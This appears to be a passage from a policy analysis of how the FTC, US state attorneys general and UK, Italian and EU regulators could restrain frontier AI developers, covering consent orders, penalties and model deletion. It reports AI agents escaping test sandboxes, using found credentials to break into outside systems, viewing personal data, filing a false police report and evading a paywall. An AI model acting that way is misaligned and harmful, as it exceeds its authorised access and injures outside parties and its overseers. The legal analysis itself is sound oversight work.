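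The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Outside organisations will probably receive demands later, and these may include METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, because the FTC is investigating it as well. The FTC Act excludes most nonprofits, so the agency can question METR much more easily than it can sue it.

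By early December the FTC had not announced a complaint against any of the companies. *美FTC被曝加大对Anthropic、OpenAI等AI巨头调查力度*, a Chinese-language report by 杨, relays a September interview in which an FTC official told the New York Post that the agency was not asking the companies to stop or change anything while it investigated. So the investigation has not yet set any guardrail, except perhaps by making the companies more careful.

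A company that objects to a demand first negotiates its scope with the FTC's lawyers. It has at most 20 days from service to ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand. If it still refuses to comply, the FTC cannot fine it and has to ask a federal judge to order compliance, which judges usually do. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate on suspicion of a violation, or "just because it wants assurance" that there isn't one. But in August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked a demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, because it was probably retaliation for the group's speech.

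Testimony is the best way to answer Lina Khan's question about what executives knew. OpenAI's records may show that a team saw agents reaching the internet in late May, but it may take a witness to say whom the team told. But executives can refuse to answer questions that might expose them to prosecution. According to 杨, President Trump has hinted that violations would go quickly to the Justice Department, which gives the executives' lawyers good reason to recommend silence.

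Investigations often last more than a year, and many end without any announcement. In July 2023, when Khan was chair, the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for information about ChatGPT's false statements about real people and a leak of users' data. The investigation has not led to a public case.

### The complaint

To bring a case, the commissioners must vote that they have "reason to believe" the company broke the law and that a case would serve the public. Staff usually show the company a draft complaint first, and most companies settle then. If the company doesn't settle, the FTC can bring the case in federal court or before the agency's own tribunal.

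In the tribunal, an administrative judge who works for the FTC hears the evidence. The commissioners decide any appeal, and the company can then go to a federal appeals court. If the FTC wins, it gets a cease and desist order, which can forbid the practice and require related safeguards. The LabMD case took almost five years from complaint to final ruling, and the FTC lost. Since *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), a company can also ask another court to declare the tribunal unconstitutional before the case ends.

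Anthropic's prospectus gives some idea of the evidence the FTC would have about the four models that got out of their test environments. Almazora reports that the sessions in which this happened lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In one, an early version of a model found a saved password and used it to gain administrator access to an outside organisation's computers. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed one person's personal data.

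This is strong evidence of carelessness, because somebody should have noticed in less than ten hours, but it is weak evidence of consumer injury. The FTC could point to only one person whose data the model saw, and Anthropic says it notified everyone affected. The agency would have an easier case if the marketing materials contained a promise about containment.

### Asking a court to stop the conduct

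Under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC may ask a federal court for an injunction before a case is over if a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. The judge considers whether the FTC will probably win and whether an injunction would serve the public. In fraud cases, judges sometimes freeze a company's assets within days, before the company knows about the suit. Competition agencies in several other countries can order temporary measures themselves, but the FTC has to persuade a judge.

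Suppose the FTC had learned in September 2026 that OpenAI was about to release GPT-6.1 Astra despite its poor alignment tests, and that OpenAI's advertising described the model as reliable. The FTC could have asked a court to stop the release or the advertising, which is the closest it comes to a power to block a model in advance. But OpenAI would have contested the request with its own experts, and a judge with no technical training would have had to decide within weeks whether the test results made the advertising false. The judge might well have ordered OpenAI to correct the advertising and let it release the model. The FTC would also have had to know about the tests in time, and companies do not have to report them to the agency.

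In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the FTC could not use section 13(b) against conduct that had ended years earlier, unless the company was about to repeat it. OpenAI has cut off live internet access during frontier training since the Hugging Face intrusion, and would argue that there is nothing left to stop. The FTC could reply that the company's earlier fixes had failed. If the judge sided with OpenAI, the agency would have to use its own tribunal, which is slower.

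### The gap in money remedies

For about forty years the FTC also used section 13(b) to get money back for consumers. The section mentions only injunctions, but lower courts had read it as allowing refunds. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading. A lower court had ordered $1.27 billion in payment from Scott Tucker, whose payday lending companies had misled borrowers about the cost of their loans. The Court held that an injunction deals with future conduct, and that Congress had provided for refunds elsewhere in the Act, with conditions.

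The FTC said it had used section 13(b) to return more than $11 billion to consumers over the previous five years. In July 2021, the House of Representatives passed a bill to restore that power, but the Senate did not.

Unless a company has broken a specific rule, section 19 requires the FTC to win a final order in its own tribunal before it can sue for compensation. It must then prove in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A developer that hid failed safety tests from its customers might meet that standard, but one whose engineers connected the wrong cable would not. If a badly contained agent exposed people's data, they would therefore probably get nothing from an FTC case unless the company agreed to pay.

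Penalties punish a company rather than compensate its victims, and a first violation of section 5 usually carries none. Congress banned unfair and deceptive practices in very broad terms, and it would be harsh to fine a company for breaking a standard that nobody had spelled out. The FTC therefore normally has to issue an order first and can seek a penalty only if the company disobeys it. The main exceptions are below. The maximum penalty has been $53,088 per violation since January 2025.

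| What the FTC can prove | Refunds | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| An unfair or deceptive practice, in federal court | None since AMG | None |
| The same practice in its own tribunal, and then in court that it was dishonest or fraudulent | Yes | None |
| A knowing breach of an FTC rule | Yes | Up to $53,088 per violation |
| A practice that the company knew the FTC had condemned in an earlier contested case | Only by the slower tribunal route | Up to $53,088 per violation |
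| A breach of the company's own FTC order | Sometimes | Up to $53,088 per violation |
| A breach of certain other statutes, such as those on online subscriptions and children's privacy | Usually | Usually |

The FTC has used the statutes in the last row to obtain some large recent recoveries. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion penalty, over claims that it had signed people up for Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult. Doxo, an online bill payment company, and two of its founders settled for $2.1 million in 2026 after a judge ruled partly in the FTC's favour, according to Law360's *Doxo To Pay FTC $2.1M Over Misleading Ads And Fees*. That case had started two years earlier. AI developers also sell subscriptions and have young users, so these statutes could apply to parts of their business, but neither covers an agent that breaks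 into a server.

The FTC could make more use of its earlier contested cases. In 2023 it warned about 670 sellers of health products that it had already held unsupported advertising claims to be illegal. A seller who kept making such claims after receiving the letter could face penalties for a first offence. A similar letter to AI developers about unsupported safety claims would take weeks rather than years. The letter could not cover poor containment, because the FTC has never won a contested order on that, and a consent order is not enough.

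### Consent orders and the price of breaking them

Most FTC cases end in a consent order. The company and the staff negotiate the terms, the commissioners vote to accept them, and the public has 30 days to comment before the order becomes final. This may take only a few months once both sides want to settle.

A settlement can include money that the FTC would have struggled to win in court. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. It had accused them of deceiving customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening".

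If a company breaks an administrative order, a court can impose a penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation. Each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation.

The maximum penalty depends heavily on what counts as one violation. Suppose OpenAI had already been under an order to notify the victim of any intrusion within five days of finding it. It had the Medicare breach on record by 12 August and told Services Australia on 10 September, so it would have been 24 days late. At $53,088 a day, the maximum would be about $1.27 million, a negligible amount for a company of that size. If the order also banned false safety claims and OpenAI sent one to a million subscribers, counting each message as a violation would raise the maximum to about $53 billion.

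No court would award that much. In 1981 a federal appeals court agreed that Reader's Digest had violated an FTC order nearly 18 million times, once for each promotional item it mailed that looked like a cheque or other valuable document. At the maximum then of $10,000 per violation, the penalty could have reached about $179 billion, but the company paid $1.75 million, or roughly ten cents an item. Judges consider whether the company acted in good faith, how much harm it did, what it gained, what it can afford and how large a penalty is needed to make companies take FTC orders seriously. A maximum based on millions of identical messages far exceeds what most of these factors would justify.

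Settlements follow the same pattern. Twitter signed an order on privacy and security in 2011. From 2013 it targeted advertising using phone numbers and email addresses that people had given for account security. It paid $150 million in 2022, about a dollar for each of the more than 140 million people affected. The delay is at least as worrying as the amount, because the practice went on for six years under the order.

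The FTC must usually offer a penalty case to the Justice Department before taking it to court itself. The department then has 45 days to decide whether to bring the case.

### Orders to delete a model

An order can also take away what a company gained from breaking the law. If a company trained a model on data that it obtained illegally, deleting the data alone would leave it with a product built from that data. The FTC has therefore made several companies delete the models too:

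- Everalbum ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that it had misled users about face recognition and used their photos to develop face recognition software for businesses. Under its 2021 order the company had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos.
- WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a diet app to children as young as eight. The government alleged that it had collected their data without proper permission from their parents. In 2022 the company paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete any models built with the data.
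- Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and staff followed or accused innocent customers after false matches. Its 2023 settlement banned it from using the technology for security for five years and required it to delete the images and any models developed from them.

These were all fairly narrow systems, and all three companies agreed to the terms. No court has upheld a deletion order against a company that fought it. The FTC would argue that deletion only stops a company from continuing to use what it took. A developer would reply that deletion confiscates past gains, which section 13(b) does not allow after AMG. The agency might be more likely to succeed in its own tribunal, where it can impose terms that are reasonably related to the violation.

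A frontier model would be a much harder case. Suppose a developer quietly changed its terms of service and trained on customers' old emails, as Khan's FTC warned companies not to do. The emails might be only a thousandth of the training data, but engineers cannot reliably remove the influence of those emails from the finished model. The developer would have to train a new one without them, perhaps at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It may also have used the old model to produce training data for newer ones, and the FTC would have to decide which of those to include in the order. If the developer had let people download the model, deleting its own copy would achieve very little.

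A deadline would be more proportionate. The developer could stop training on the emails at once and retire the affected model within, say, nine months. Developers replace their models about that often anyway, so this would cost them much less than immediate deletion. But an ordinary FTC case would probably take longer than that, and if the developer had already retired the model for its own reasons, the order would have to cover the model's successors to have any effect.

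An order to delete data and models mostly does not fit the incidents of 2026, because the complaint is that developers failed to contain their agents, and nobody has shown that they built the agents from stolen data. If a developer later trained a model on logs containing files its agents had taken, the FTC would have grounds to demand that it delete those files and any models trained on them. Otherwise, a temporary ban on running an agent without a particular control would address the danger more directly.

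### Rules under section 18

Orders bind one company at a time, but section 18 of the FTC Act lets the agency write a rule for all companies. A company that knowingly breaks the rule can face penalties for a first offence. The FTC can also seek refunds for violations without first going through its own tribunal, which would close most of the gap left by AMG.

The procedure is slow. Jeffrey Lubbers, a law professor, found in 2015 that rules made this way had taken more than five years on average. The FTC has to publish its idea for comment, then propose the text of a rule, show that the practice is prevalent, analyse the costs and benefits, and hold a hearing if anyone asks for one. People at the hearing may be able to cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts.

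The agency can go faster when hardly anyone objects. In 2024 it finished a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies after a little over two years. Its "click-to-cancel" rule on subscriptions took five years, and a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main requirements were due to take effect. The FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis that the law requires for any rule that will affect the economy by more than $100 million a year. Any rule on testing frontier models would pass that threshold, and the developers could afford to search the record for a similar mistake.

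Prevalence would be one of the easier things to prove, because several of the few frontier developers have reported that their agents got out of test environments. It would be harder to describe the illegal practice specifically enough in terms that still fit the models of 2031. A rule requiring developers to promptly notify anyone whose systems their agents had entered might last, but one that listed tests probably would not. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Andrew Ferguson rejects detailed European-style requirements and wants to enforce existing law, so he seems unlikely to try either rule.

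### A consent order for a company that makes agents

The consent order is therefore the FTC's most realistic way to set guardrails under existing law. It is faster than a rule, and a company can agree to terms that the FTC could not have won at trial. For example, an order could cover models that the company uses only internally, where consumer protection law is weak.

After LabMD, the terms have to be specific. An order against a developer whose agents had broken into other people's systems might look like this (the figures are illustrative):

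| Term | What the company would have to do | Failure it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Apply the order to every model that can run programs or contact other computers, whether or not customers use it | An internal agent breached the Medicare portal |
| Testing | Before each release, and before wide internal use, give the agent at least 1,000 tasks that tempt it to exceed its permissions, and send the FTC the results | GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly had trouble staying within authorised tasks |
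| Access limits | Run hacking tests only on machines with no route to the internet, have someone outside the test team confirm this on the same day, and stop any agent within five minutes of an outside connection | Anthropic's agents stayed connected for 10 hours or more |
| Logs | Record who authorised each task, what the agent could use and what it did, and have staff review every suspicious run within seven days | OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare breach |
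| Incident notice | Contact the victim's security staff within 72 hours of finding an intrusion, and the FTC within five days | OpenAI wrote to an address meant for tips from the public |
| Outside assessment | Pay for an assessment every six months by an assessor whom the FTC approves and who reports to both the company and the agency | Companies choose their own auditors under the September accord |

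The logs would probably be the easiest term to agree on. Ferguson has said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan infers that, to defend themselves under section 5, companies will need detailed records of what they allowed their agents to do. Without these records, the FTC could not check most of the other terms.

The testing term sets no pass mark, because experts do not agree on one. The company would have to measure how often its agent exceeds its permissions, and could not make advertising claims that contradict the results. It could still release an agent that often exceeds them, as long as it was honest about it. A stricter order could make the company choose its own limit, tell the FTC in advance, and hold back any agent that exceeded that limit. The developer would still set the standard, as it does now, but it would pay a penalty for ignoring it.

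Outside assessments have missed problems before. Facebook's 2012 order required regular privacy assessments, and in 2017 its assessor, the accounting firm PwC, reported that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. For part of the period PwC examined, Facebook knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained users' data. Since 2019, the FTC's orders have barred assessors from relying mainly on what managers tell them. For AI, the agency would also need to find assessors with enough technical skill, and it is investigating one of the best-known AI assessors.

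The order's terms would also become outdated. A company can ask the FTC to change an order, but the agency has 120 days to decide, and the company may have released another model by then. The order could instead let the company replace a safeguard if the assessor certified that the new one was at least as good and FTC staff did not object within 30 days. The usual twenty-year term seems too long for an order this detailed. Five years would be more sensible, with the notice and logging duties lasting longer.

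The hardest part may be getting a developer to sign a consent order, which would expose it to penalties and delays that its rivals do not face. Anthropic has a reason to settle. Curi reported that it has told investors the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. But a company that expects the FTC to struggle to prove consumer injury might prefer to wait. The agency would have a better chance if it offered similar terms to every developer it is investigating at once, so that none lost customers by agreeing first. It should also make each unnotified victim and each day of delay a separate violation, because otherwise a large developer could treat the penalty for not notifying victims as a minor expense.

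## What state attorneys general and agencies outside the United States can do

A developer that waits instead of settling with the FTC still faces other enforcers. By mid-October 2026, nine states had sued OpenAI, while the FTC had sued none of the companies it was investigating. Texas has also sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The states have some remedies that the FTC lacks, and agencies abroad have others.

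### Penalties for a first violation

Every state has a general consumer protection statute. Lawyers call many of these "little FTC Acts" because legislators modelled them on section 5. State courts often look to FTC decisions when interpreting them. Florida's courts, for example, use almost the same tests for deception and unfairness as the FTC.

Most states can get a penalty for a first violation, which the FTC usually cannot do under section 5. The maximum per violation is $2,500 in California, $40,000 in Iowa and, for wilful violations, $10,000 in Florida. In Florida, a company acts wilfully if it "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so the standard covers carelessness as well as fraud. States can also ask for refunds, because the Supreme Court's AMG decision limited only the FTC.

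Total penalties can be large even when the penalty per violation is low. California sued Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of its pelvic mesh implants. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. The state did not have to show that the company had broken an earlier order.

Some state laws also forbid more than section 5 does. Florida bans "unconscionable" practices as well as unfair and deceptive ones. California's Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful" business practice, so a plaintiff can use it to enforce a duty in another statute. The California law may help when an agent harms someone who is not an ordinary consumer, though the plaintiff would still have to show the developer broke the other law.

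### Florida's complaint

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, more than a month before the Hugging Face intrusion. In its ten-count *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it could encourage suicide, help people plan violence and make teenagers dependent on it.

In its deception claim, Florida compares OpenAI's advertising with ChatGPT's behaviour. One campaign showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, and Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida objects that the advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and cites a study in which AI chatbots gave faulty answers to around 45 percent of questions about world events. The study is weak evidence against OpenAI in particular, because it covered several companies' chatbots and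 only questions about the news. A court might also dismiss Altman's line as puffery.

OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" is a better target for Florida. Parents are likely to rely on a claim about their children's safety, and the state can check it by finding out what the default settings blocked. But the word "helps" gives OpenAI a partial defense, since a safeguard can help without always working.

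The complaint also goes beyond consumer protection law, with claims for negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance, which the FTC cannot bring. For the design claim, Florida argues that OpenAI could have built ChatGPT "without the harm-causing features", but this gives little indication of what engineers should change. The complaint is more specific about testing, alleging that OpenAI ignored its own scientists' warnings and that Altman personally pushed out the model GPT-4o without sufficient safety review. If internal records support these allegations, Florida could use the company's own experts to show what a careful developer would have done, without needing an industry standard.

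Florida drafted its complaint to keep the case in state court. If a lawsuit includes a federal claim, the company being sued can usually move it to federal court, so the complaint disclaims any federal claims. Florida does accuse OpenAI of breaking the federal law on children's online privacy, but only as evidence of an unfair practice under Florida law.

The orders Florida requested in June were fairly modest. The most detailed would make OpenAI notify parents and get verifiable consent before collecting data from children under 13. Others would forbid it to misrepresent the risks of ChatGPT or break the state's consumer protection law. None would require a particular safety test. In September, after the summer's incidents, Florida asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development while the case runs (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*).

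### From a joint inquiry to eight lawsuits

Other states began with an investigation. In June 2026, a few days after filing for a public share sale, OpenAI received a subpoena from several attorneys general about the safety of ChatGPT's users. The company promised to respond "constructively". The Associated Press asked a dozen attorneys general for details and got no replies, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) described the request as covering a wide range of topics.

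After the Hugging Face intrusion, attorneys general began asking about agents too. Pennsylvania joined a coalition that wrote to OpenAI, saying the company may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, published by the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states shared the same lawyers and that the complaints contained long identical passages. Sharing the work lets a small state take on a large company. All the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, and the group is much smaller than the 42 who joined litigation against Meta in 2023, according to *Eight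 States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the states are reusing much of their case against Meta, which agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. Their two main claims are that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Bernard and Hendrix list the alleged harms, which include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, help with violence and poor tax advice. The states also argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering and humanlike to keep people using it.

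The complaints also cite the Hugging Face intrusion, and Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. That count puts the company's internal testing before a court, in addition to its chatbot. Iowa will have to connect a test that went wrong in OpenAI's systems to consumers in Iowa.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, and that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger guardrails and parental controls. It also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. The new protections may persuade a judge that a broad order is unnecessary, but they do not show that OpenAI's earlier advertising was true. Its call for industry-wide policies is more reasonable, since orders against OpenAI alone would not bind its rivals.

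### What Arkansas wants a judge to order

Arkansas's complaint, case number 23cv-26-2984, relies on the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and its Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act. According to Stan, the state wants $10,000 for each violation and another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person. If a court found that OpenAI had misled 100,000 residents once each, the maximum would be $1 billion before the additional penalties. A judge would probably award far less, but the FTC could not seek any penalty on the same facts.

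Arkansas also wants two orders that would be real guardrails on frontier AI:

- OpenAI would have to stop testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirmed that its safeguards work.
- It could not build models that improve themselves until it could show that they would act in line with human values.

The first order could be made precise enough to enforce if the court named the monitors and listed the safeguards they had to check. But it would also restrict the tests developers use to find out whether a model is dangerous, so it would need an exception for tests in proper isolation. The second order would be very hard to enforce, because experts do not agree on how to show that a model shares human values, or on whose values should count. The LabMD decision does not bind an Arkansas judge, but an order this vague would raise the same problem.

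A county court may also hesitate to control research in California. Arkansas has an obvious interest in what OpenAI sells to its residents, but a weaker one in models that nobody there can use. The judge could more easily require warnings, age checks or an outside assessment of the version sold in the state. OpenAI might then make the same changes everywhere, because that would be simpler than maintaining a separate version for Arkansas.

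Zephyr Teachout's argument that companies cannot easily win the support of fifty attorneys general looks stronger after these suits. But different courts could impose different safeguards on the same model. One judge might require OpenAI to keep conversations so that it can detect planned violence, while another might order it to delete teenagers' data quickly. The states could avoid this by negotiating one settlement, as they often do in large consumer cases. That settlement would work much like an FTC consent order, and OpenAI would have more reason to sign it because the states can seek penalties for first violations.

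### The nonprofits' case in California

Private groups have made some of the most direct claims about rogue agents. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police and an agent that got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data.

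The suit names five rival developers, which reduces the problem of burdening only one. But private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property, a limit that California's voters added in 2004. In 2023 the state's highest court ruled that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending its own resources to respond to a threat, so the nonprofits could plausibly meet it. California's attorney general would not need to prove a loss and could seek penalties as well as a court order.

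### State laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically for the largest developers. These laws do not require an attorney general to find a deceived customer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York has already opened registration, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

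| | Florida's consumer protection law | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must prove | An unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practice | For example, that a developer failed to publish its framework, follow it or report an incident | For example, that a developer failed to publish its framework or report an incident |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
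| Maximum penalty | $10,000 per wilful violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The September accord leaves such audits voluntary.

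SB 53 requires developers to disclose their safeguards, and it covers some risks from models used only inside the company. Developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks. But developers still write their own safety frameworks, so California cannot make them adopt better safeguards.

SB 53's incident rules are also narrower than they look. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to escape the developer's controls, but it excludes deception during an evaluation and requires evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody and began during a test, so it may not have been reportable.

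The Medicare breach raises the same difficulty. If it had counted as a reportable incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August under California's 15-day rule, or by 15 August under a 72-hour rule like New York's, well before it told Services Australia. But the state laws require a report to the state, so the victim might not have found out any sooner.

The penalties are also modest. A million dollars equals the penalty for 100 violations at Florida's maximum rate, and a chatbot with millions of users could easily produce more than 100. A violation is easier to prove under a new statute but may bring larger penalties under an old one.

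### Whether federal law will override the states

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws, but by early December 2026 it had not done so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked for proposals for a national law.

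An executive order cannot cancel a state statute. The Justice Department would have to convince a judge that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. A court would also have to agree with the FTC's proposed view that section 5 overrides some state AI laws. Until a court or Congress acts, developers have to obey SB 53 and prepare for the New York and Illinois laws.

Which state claims survive any federal override will depend largely on its wording. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would override state laws on frontier AI, which would threaten SB 53 more than Florida's consumer protection law. The draft bill Anthropic circulated in 2026 would also have stopped state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, which might have blocked part of what Arkansas wants. Claims about children are probably the safest, since even Trump's order said the proposed national law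 should leave state child safety protections alone.

### The UK's power to fine without going to court

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces both competition and consumer law. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide that a company broke consumer law and fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover without going to court. A developer with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $2 billion for a first violation, although it could appeal.

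In November 2025 the CMA opened its first investigations under this power, into hidden fees and pressure selling, not AI, at eight companies including ticket sellers and driving schools. In March 2026 it published guidance for businesses that use AI agents to deal with consumers. It explained that a business is responsible for what its agents do, much as the Canadian tribunal had decided about Air Canada's chatbot. The guidance is the kind of warning to companies that the FTC has been removing, but it mostly concerns businesses that use agents rather than the developers that train them.

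The CMA has gone further with its competition powers. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA set rules for the company without first proving a violation. The decision covered the AI summaries in Google's search results but not its Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the CMA proposed a rule that would let publishers keep their material out of those summaries without leaving ordinary search. This is a guardrail that an existing agency could set for a particular company. But Parliament had to pass a law in 2024 to give the CMA this authority, which is meant to deal with market power, not dangerous models.

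### Italy's case against DeepSeek

In June 2025 the AGCM, Italy's competition and consumer protection authority, opened an investigation into DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It suspected that DeepSeek had not warned users clearly enough about "hallucinations", the false information that chatbots sometimes produce. Florida makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's advertisements.

The AGCM can fine a company up to €10 million for an unfair commercial practice, but it did not fine DeepSeek. By January 2026 it had accepted binding commitments from the company to make its warnings clearer and easier to find, including in Italian. If DeepSeek breaks these commitments, the authority can impose a fine or reopen the case.

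Getting a foreign developer to change what it tells users took about half a year. The case was fairly easy to settle because the company could add a warning at little expense and without retraining its model. A similar approach could work for AI agents, with developers telling customers how often an agent exceeded its permissions in tests, but these disclosures would not protect outsiders such as Hugging Face.

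### The European Commission and general-purpose models

The European Commission has the broadest powers of the three. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

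Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and access to a model for testing. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not have to show that the developer deceived anyone or injured consumers, so it can act on poor test results in a way that the FTC cannot.

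The Commission spent the first year mainly on getting developers to comply voluntarily. In July 2025 it published a code of practice that companies can use to show they meet their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta is still bound by the Act and has to show compliance in another way.

The Commission opened its best-known case about a frontier developer's product under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which makes very large online platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. In January 2026 it began investigating the social network X over sexualised fake images made with its chatbot, Grok. The law applied because people were using Grok on a large platform, and it would not cover an agent in a developer's own test environment.

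Even the AI Act may not fully cover such an agent. It generally exempts research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI's agents were in a test when they broke into Hugging Face. Signatories to the code are supposed to manage risks during development as well, but a developer could argue that the Act does not require this. The Commission can also withdraw a model only from the European market, so a developer could keep training it in the United States and sell it everywhere else.

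## What delayed enforcement costs

American and European agencies have spent about five years or more on many of their biggest cases against technology companies. In 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. said in the Microsoft antitrust case that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". The same court now has appeals pending in cases against Meta and Google that began in 2020. Frontier AI changes faster than desktop software did, so a guardrail imposed after a case of that length may apply to models no longer in use.

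### What waiting costs, and what haste costs

Delay can do damage in four ways:

- The harm continues. If a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice, they go on receiving it while the agency investigates.
- Market positions harden. A company that wins users through illegal conduct also gains revenue, data and customers' habits, and it keeps most of these after the conduct stops.
- Evidence and remedies go stale. Engineers change jobs and forget, and once a developer retires a model, outsiders may be unable to repeat the tests that it failed.
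- Companies learn that nobody enforces the rules. In *The Deterrent Effect of Antitrust Enforcement* (1981), Michael Block, Frederick Nold and Joseph Sidak studied price-fixing by American bakers. When the Justice Department brought a case in one city, bakers in nearby cities lowered their markups too. A case that comes years late probably loses much of that effect.

Continuing harm grows roughly in proportion to the length of the delay. The other effects of delay can happen suddenly, for instance in the month when most customers settle on one product or when a company deletes its logs.

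An agency that acts early usually has less evidence. It may ban something useful, which is the error supporters of restraint fear most, or lose in court and set a precedent that weakens its next case. It may also write an order for the wrong product because it cannot yet tell how the technology will develop.

### FTC v. Meta

The FTC reviewed and allowed Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012, and did not stop its purchase of WhatsApp in 2014. In December 2020 it sued to undo both deals, arguing that Facebook, now called Meta, had bought its most likely rivals to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. The case went to trial in spring 2025, and Meta won on 18 November.

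Judge James Boasberg based his decision on the market as it stood in 2025. He wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that the landscape "has changed markedly" since the FTC sued. People now use Facebook and Instagram mainly to watch videos that an algorithm picks for them, and they can do the same on TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg found that the four apps had "nearly identical main features", as quoted in Reason Foundation's *Federal Trade Commission fails to convince judge that Meta monopolizes social media*. Once he counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors, Meta no longer had a monopoly.

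This mattered because the FTC had sued under section 13(b), its power to seek injunctions against present or imminent violations. The law firm WSGR explains that the court therefore required proof of a current monopoly. Another firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, points out that Meta could win even if it had held monopoly power when it bought the two companies.

One reading is that the market corrected itself. TikTok, which few Americans had heard of in 2017, became a serious rival to Meta without any court intervention. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC's Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta* (2026) calls the suit "regulator's remorse" over a deal the FTC had allowed. Meta adds that friends' posts now make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's news feed and 5 percent of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*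 (2026).

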